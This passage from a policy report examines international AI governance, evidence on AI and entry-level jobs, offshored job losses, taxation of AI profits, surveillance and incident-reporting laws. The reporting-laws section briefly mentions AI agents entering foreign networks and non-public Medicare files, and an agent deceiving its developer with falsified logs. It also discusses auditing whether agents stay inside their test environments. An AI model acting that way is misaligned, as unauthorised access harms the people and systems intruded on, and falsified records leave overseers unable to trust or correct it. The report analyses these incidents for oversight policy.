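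The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, replies that how states should build AI capacity is a political question anyway. He also argues that the UN's plans depend on investment by the companies that already dominate AI, and so risk deepening the dependence that the panel describes. This criticism is fair if those companies keep control of what they build, but weaker if local institutions own the equipment and can change suppliers.

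The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6–7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants attended, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. The United States sent a White House adviser rather than a minister. In written consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

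The Geneva meeting produced a summary by its chairs, not an agreement. The representatives of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair the next meeting in New York on 3–4 May 2027, and must hold talks among governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). These understandings will feed into a wider UN review in September 2027. The panel has a three-year mandate, but Tanner and colleagues report that the Dialogue currently has a mandate for only this one more meeting. Neither body owns chips or can order a government to share them. The process might help poorer countries agree on what to ask for, but it offers little to a state that fears attack.

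### Wider access as a source of stability or danger

Supporters of wide access argue that a country with good AI of its own has less to lose from a rival's progress, has less reason to panic, and is harder to blackmail. Plan A favors several comparable projects partly for the same reasons. Shared benefits could also give weaker states a reason to accept limits on AI development, as Todd's proposed treaty would.

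Harmful abilities could spread along with useful ones. Chatham House warns that some countries might advertise a lack of safeguards to attract buyers, much as a few now sell spyware to governments that cannot develop their own. Separate national systems could also give attackers less reason for restraint, because an attack would be less likely to spread to their own side's computers. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which investigators attributed to Russian proxies, was aimed at Ukraine but also harmed organisations linked to Russia.

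The commitment problem makes this trade-off worse. A leading state that keeps a model on its own servers can screen users, but it can also cut them all off. If it hands over the weights, it can do neither. No guarantee fully avoids this choice, but governments can choose differently for different models. A model that reads scans or translates tax forms can spread widely with little risk. It is probably worth holding back a model that helps design pathogens, even if that leaves some countries dependent.

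States that are behind can already partly protect ordinary services by keeping open-weight models as backups. A health ministry, for example, can download one and keep it on a few servers, each costing a few hundred thousand dollars. The model would be some months behind the best closed models, which matters little for most hospital work. The ministry would still need staff to run it and, eventually, replacement chips from abroad. A state that fears attack instead needs forces that could survive a first strike and good evidence about the leader's military plans. The leader could provide that evidence only by opening some of the programmes it most wants to keep secret.

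## Whether job losses and other domestic problems stay domestic

The claim that a few international measures can manage most of the danger leaves job losses and similar problems to national governments. But a problem is fully domestic only if its cause, effects and remedy all lie in one country.

Suppose a law firm in Ohio replaces a paralegal with an American AI model. The firm, the paralegal and the government that pays her unemployment benefit are all in the United States. If the firm instead cancels a contract with a document-review company in Manila, the jobs disappear in the Philippines, and the Philippine government has to help the workers while the AI developer pays most of its taxes elsewhere.

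| Problem | Cause | Effects | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job losses at home | Domestic employers, often using foreign models | Mostly domestic | National, if the government can raise the money |
| Lost outsourcing work | Employers abroad | Domestic | National, but the government can't influence the cause |
| AI profits that go abroad | Tax treaties and company structures | Smaller national budgets | Needs other governments' consent |
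| Concentrated power and surveillance | Mostly domestic officials and companies | Domestic at first | Courts, legislatures, elections |

### Fewer first jobs, but no mass unemployment

The best-known evidence that AI already affects employment comes from American payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed a fixed group of firms that use the payroll company ADP and together employ 3.5 to 5 million people. They ranked occupations by how far language models could take over their tasks. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. It grew by about 10% in the other three. The gap is therefore

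1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 19%

The 19% figure mainly reflects firms hiring fewer young workers, not 19% of them losing their jobs. More experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education that occupations require, some of it began before ChatGPT, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. But the declines are mostly in jobs where people use AI to replace tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it as an assistant.

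Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no sign of the same problem in the US government's monthly household survey. They studied people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for work. Unemployment did not spike compared with the four previous summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. They got the same result when they also counted people who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one.

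Both findings can be right. Working in a shop would be a real loss for a graduate who wanted to be a programmer. She would be missing from the exposed occupations in the payroll data, but the household survey would count her as employed.

Remote work is another possible cause of the fall in entry-level hiring. Beginners are harder to supervise and learn more slowly at a distance, so firms may prefer experienced people. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tested this with 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Jobs that suit remote work are largely the same jobs that AI could affect (rank correlation 0.77). In separate models, high exposure to either remote work or AI predicts a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they put both into one model,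 the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Liberty Street Economics, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog, roughly estimates that remote work explains 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment between 2017–19 and 2022–24. Both studies cover years when AI was weaker and fewer firms used it. The gap in the payroll data kept widening until mid-2026, which remote work alone would not obviously explain. *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau paper, supports both accounts. It finds that hiring of young workers fell in exposed industries right after ChatGPT appeared, and that some trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

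*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a Danish study, avoids part of this problem because it has data on which firms use AI. It compares employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 with the path those firms were already on. By late 2025, these adopters had fallen 11% further behind their paths than other firms had. The whole effect came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired less but did not lay off more people. These firms are too small a part of the economy to change national employment. Firms that adopt AI early may also differ from others in ways the comparison misses, but the study is better evidence than a ranking of occupations.

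### Results from the last quarter of 2026

Several countries published new figures between October and December. In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen most in occupations exposed to AI, though firms that used AI intensively employed about as many people in total as other firms (*Generative AI*; figures in Bertheau, 2026, *L'IA ne licencie pas (encore) les jeunes*). Germany's ifo Institute reported that full-time employment of 20- to 24-year-olds in highly exposed jobs fell 14%, from about 279,000 to 239,000 (Infobae, 2026, *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada*). Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had affected youth hiring (HeadTopics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*).

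| Country | Measure, late 2022 to 2026 | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Employment, ages 22–25 | −11% | +10% |
| France | Permanent hires, ages 21–29 | −28.3% | −7.5% |
| Germany | Employment, all ages | +1.8% | −6.4% |
| Canada | Hiring rate, ages 15–29 | 3.2% to 3.0% | 4.0% to 3.3% |

The Canadian figures, unlike the American and French ones, show youth hiring falling more in the jobs that AI affects least. The German total also rose in exposed jobs, so any harm there falls on beginners. Smaller age groups and longer education could also explain part of that.

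French vacancy data suggest that AI may be hurting the job prospects of experienced workers as well as beginners. Coface, a credit insurer, and a French jobs observatory found that vacancies had grown more slowly in AI-exposed occupations at every level of experience, and saw similar overall patterns in Germany and Sweden (IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026)). Vacancies are a weaker measure than jobs, because a firm can advertise without hiring.

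Layoffs that employers blame on AI remain few. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) counted 75,321 job cuts announced by US employers in November. Employers cited AI for 20,992 of them, and for 142,393 in the first eleven months of the year, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs*. US employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so the eleven-month AI total is less than 1% of all layoffs. That total may be too high because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or too low because they need not announce that they have stopped hiring. US unemployment was 4% in November.

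AI probably explains part of the fall in entry-level hiring, but nobody has reliably measured how much. The effect could grow quickly. At Anthropic, which uses AI far more than most companies, AI agents worked six hours in August for every hour an employee worked, and the company was hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*). In the AI Futures Project's scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37.

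### What one government can do

Retraining, the most popular remedy for job losses, depends on knowing which jobs will last. Economists at Goldman Sachs used an occupation's exposure to AI, the industry's use of AI and whether the employer had abolished the post to identify American workers who had probably lost their jobs to AI. Infobae's *Los despedidos de trabajos expuestos a la IA tardan un mes más* (2026) reports that these workers took about a month longer than others to find new work. Many, especially older workers, moved to jobs at least as exposed to AI.

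Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. An American programme for workers over 50 who had lost their jobs to imports paid half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years. A worker whose pay fell from $60,000 to $48,000 would have lost $24,000 over two years and received the maximum $10,000. Wage insurance could help many people, since about half of the long-serving American workers who lost jobs in 2023–25 and found new full-time work earned less than before. But it doesn't help graduates who have never been hired, because they have no previous wage to insure. Subsidies for first jobs or apprenticeships would fit the evidence better.

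Governments can extend unemployment benefits and other income support to more people, but they need revenue to fund it. More than four-fifths of US federal revenue comes from personal income and payroll taxes, which fall mainly on wages. If AI shifted income from workers to the owners of companies, governments would have to tax capital or profits more heavily. Those taxes may raise less than people expect. If AI companies made $1 trillion in yearly profit and the US government took 30% of it, each American adult could receive about $1,100 a year, so the AI industry would have to be far larger to fund payments that replaced most wages.

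A rich country with large AI companies could do all this by itself. Most countries have no such companies to tax.

### Lost service exports

The clearest evidence that AI moves job losses abroad comes from Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which describes 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Anthropic's models. Only two companies had eliminated a job that someone held, while about two-thirds were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI (Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*). Nine companies had cut outside contractors. Many of those contractors worked abroad, and one financial firm dropped well over a hundred foreign data processors and developers (Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026)).

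This pattern makes sense because a company can outsource a task only if it can describe the task precisely, and such tasks are easier to give to an AI model. Contractors are also easier to drop than employees. However, Anthropic interviewed only its own customers, who do not represent American business as a whole.

The Philippines has much to lose. Its outsourcing industry, which runs call centres and back offices mostly for foreign clients, reported $38 billion in revenue and 1.82 million workers in 2024, when the whole economy produced about $462 billion.

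- Outsourcing as a share of the economy: 38 ÷ 462 = 8.2%
- A 20% fall in revenue: 0.2 × $38 billion = $7.6 billion
- The fall as a share of the economy: 7.6 ÷ 462 = 1.6%
- Jobs lost, if employment fell in proportion: about 364,000

Some of the revenue pays for foreign software or goes to foreign owners, so it does not become Philippine income. If a quarter of the revenue went abroad this way, the direct loss would be 1.2% of the economy. The workers would then spend less in local shops, and if each peso lost directly led to the loss of another half peso, the total would rise to about 1.9%. That is about a third of the Philippine economy's growth in 2024, which was about 5.7%. The country could absorb the loss over several years, but the cities with call centres would be hit much harder.

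India exports more software and business services, about $224 billion in the year to March 2025, but its economy is also larger. A 20% fall in these exports would cost about $45 billion, or 1.1% of national output.

Philippine outsourcing revenue has not yet fallen. It rose from about $32.5 billion in 2022 to $38 billion in 2024, after ChatGPT appeared. AI may help call-centre workers serve more customers and so win business from more expensive countries. But if revenue fell because American companies cancelled contracts, the Philippine government could retrain workers but would have no say over those companies.

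One country's remedy for job losses can also make them worse in another. In 2025 the US senator Bernie Moreno proposed a 25% tax on American companies' payments for outsourced work abroad, with the money going to train American workers. The tax would cause further job losses in the Philippines.

### Profits that another country taxes

Suppose a bank in a country without AI companies replaces clerks whose wages total $10 million a year with an American AI service that costs $6 million a year. The government used to collect 20% of the wages, or $2 million, in taxes and social contributions. It can now tax the bank's extra $4 million of profit, which brings in $1 million at a 25% rate. Unless the clerks quickly find other work, the government loses half the revenue just when they need benefits. Most of the tax on any profit the developer makes from the service goes to another government, because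 tax treaties generally let a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a substantial presence there.

Several countries have tried to tax the sales of foreign technology companies instead. A 3% tax on the AI service would raise $180,000, less than a fifth of the lost million. The US government considers such taxes discrimination against American companies. Canada dropped its own in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Governments also negotiated a plan through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that would have let countries tax part of the profits of the largest multinationals wherever those companies had customers. The plan needed American ratification and stalled.

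A government can charge ordinary sales tax on foreign AI services without anyone's permission, though local customers will pay most of it. It can also tax local companies that profit from using AI. Funding support for displaced workers is therefore only partly an international problem today, and AI developers' taxable profits are probably still modest because they spend so heavily on data centres. The problem would become serious if a few companies earned a large share of the world's income, because a poor country could then have the right policy for displaced workers but no way to pay for it. Promises to share AI's benefits would help only if the country leading in AI kept making the payments.

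### Job losses and foreign policy

The political scientist Ian Bremmer expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys, but he thinks displaced workers who get no help will become angrier, see their leaders as illegitimate and turn to anti-establishment politicians. Trade offers some evidence for this. The economist David Autor and colleagues found that parts of the United States that faced more competition from Chinese imports moved right politically. American policy towards China became much more hostile in the same period, though also for many other reasons.

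Something similar could happen in a country that lost its outsourcing industry. The Philippines gives American forces access to nine bases, several of them near Taiwan or the South China Sea. A presidential candidate who blamed American AI for 364,000 lost jobs might promise to reconsider that access. Such a promise is plausible, since President Rodrigo Duterte announced in 2020 that he would end an agreement on visiting American troops, though he later changed his mind. Fear of China would be a reason to keep the access, and it might well be stronger than anger about the lost jobs.

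In the United States or China, discontent could directly endanger an AI agreement. Voters who had lost work might see a deal that helped the rival catch up as another betrayal. They might also demand a slowdown, which would make an agreement easier. It is not yet known which reaction would be stronger, because AI has not caused large-scale unemployment anywhere. Workers are worried enough for politicians to notice, but they are far from revolt. In an OECD survey, 16% said they were extremely or very worried about losing their job to AI within a year, according to People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023*.

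### Concentrated power and surveillance

Daniel Kokotajlo argued to 80,000 Hours that people who no longer work lose political as well as economic power, because a government that does not need them has less reason to care about them. He also fears that one to three companies could take over most work while choosing their models' values in private. A slight bias in a popular chatbot might swing an election without anyone noticing, and a leader with an army of robots would not need soldiers' consent.

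The history of oil states gives this argument some support. Several governments that live on oil revenue pay their citizens generously and allow them little say. But Norway, which had strong institutions before it became rich from oil, stayed democratic. Politicians in democracies also court pensioners for their votes, even though pensioners do not work. People who lose their jobs may therefore keep their political power if elections and courts still function, so it is important to protect those institutions before mass unemployment arrives.

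A treaty between governments is poorly suited to this task, because the government that signs it may be the one abusing its power. Suppose a security ministry wants AI to read everything that 100 million people write or say on their phones, at 5,000 tokens per person per day. That comes to 500 billion tokens a day. A chip that handles 2,000 tokens a second could process about 173 million a day, so the ministry would need roughly 2,900 chips. Inspectors enforcing a limit on large training runs could count those chips but would find no violation, because the ministry would not be training a forbidden model.

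Some agreements could make domestic problems worse. Governments could misuse the monitoring equipment. If chip makers may sell only to licensed customers, the officials who grant licences can favour companies that support them. A ban on open-weight models would leave people with fewer alternatives to those companies.

The promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions is similarly limited. A dictator could keep it while personally ordering obedient machines to fire on protesters, an order that human soldiers might refuse.

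A few treaties aim at abuses within states. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, obliges its parties to protect human rights and democracy when they use AI. However, they don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security, which include much surveillance. Each party would also have to enforce the convention against itself.

The more useful remedies are domestic. Legislatures can require a warrant before the police use AI to search private messages, and competition authorities can stop a company from buying its rivals. Kokotajlo wants developers to publish exactly what values they train into their models, so that customers can compare them as they do the ingredients of food. An agreement like Plan A could require this in several countries at once, but the requirement would achieve little in a country where nobody was free to criticise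 what the companies published.

### Reporting and audit laws at home

International measures also depend on domestic ones. Governments can share through an incident channel only what companies have reported to them, and the Medicare delay showed how long reporting can take. The European Union (EU), two American states and China have rules that could lead companies to make such reports.

| | What companies must report | Deadline | Who receives it | Outside checks |
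|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code gives 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office | The AI Office can demand documents and test models |
| California | "Critical safety incidents" at developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | The state's emergency services office | No compulsory audits; protection for whistleblowers |
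| New York, from January 2027 | Similar to California | 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator | No compulsory audits |
| China | Major cybersecurity incidents on a company's networks | 1 to 4 hours for most operators | The cyberspace regulator, sector authorities or police | Security assessment and registration before a public launch |

None of these rules clearly covers a company's agent entering a foreign network without hurting anyone, which is the case where the channel would be most useful. California's definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk. An agent that deceives its own developer can also count, so the falsified logs in the Hugging Face attack might have qualified, but opening non-public Medicare files probably would not. The European definition also focuses on serious harm. China's deadlines are by far the shortest, but its rules mainly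 cover harm to the reporting company's own network, so a Chinese developer whose agent broke into an American port might not have to tell anyone.

The penalties also differ greatly. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in the EU. In California, the damage to its reputation would matter more than the fine.

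The United States would do better with a federal law requiring companies to report any unauthorised access by their agents, within about three days, to the office that runs the channel. State reports might not reach Washington, and the state laws may not last, since President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. China could make this change more easily, because its regulator could extend the existing duty to intrusions abroad by issuing a new rule. American officials would still not know whether Beijing passed on every report it received.

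Outside audits matter for the same reason. Company reports include only what the companies noticed and chose to reveal. China checks models before release but pays particular attention to politically sensitive answers, so its assessments provide less evidence about whether an agent will stay inside its test environment. If each country audited its own developers' agents for this behavior, using tests both had agreed on, the two governments could exchange results without sending inspectors.

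### Who would bear the cost of a slowdown

A slowdown would need much broader consent, because some people would lose money immediately. According to IBTimes UK, Goldman Sachs estimates that data-centre building has added 319,000 American construction jobs beyond the industry's normal trend since 2022. A freeze on new chips would threaten many of those jobs, but Plan A would not, because it lets data centres keep growing. AI companies would lose much less from a cap on training than from a rule that leaves chips idle, because chips that stop training new models can still serve customers.

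Public opinion on AI differs between China and the United States, the two countries that matter most. In a survey of 47,000 adults in 47 countries, 69% of Chinese respondents but only 35% of Americans thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks (*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026)). American voters may therefore be more willing than their president to accept limits on AI, and the Chinese public less willing. However, the question was not about a treaty, and people who dislike AI may be even more opposed to losing to a rival.

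Compensating people who lose out at home could help an international agreement survive. In 1962 Congress gave President Kennedy authority to cut tariffs and, as part of the same bargain, created a programme of income support and retraining for workers who lost their jobs to imports. The rules for qualifying were so strict that no worker received help until 1969. By the early 1970s the main American union federation, which had supported the bargain, was campaigning for limits on imports.
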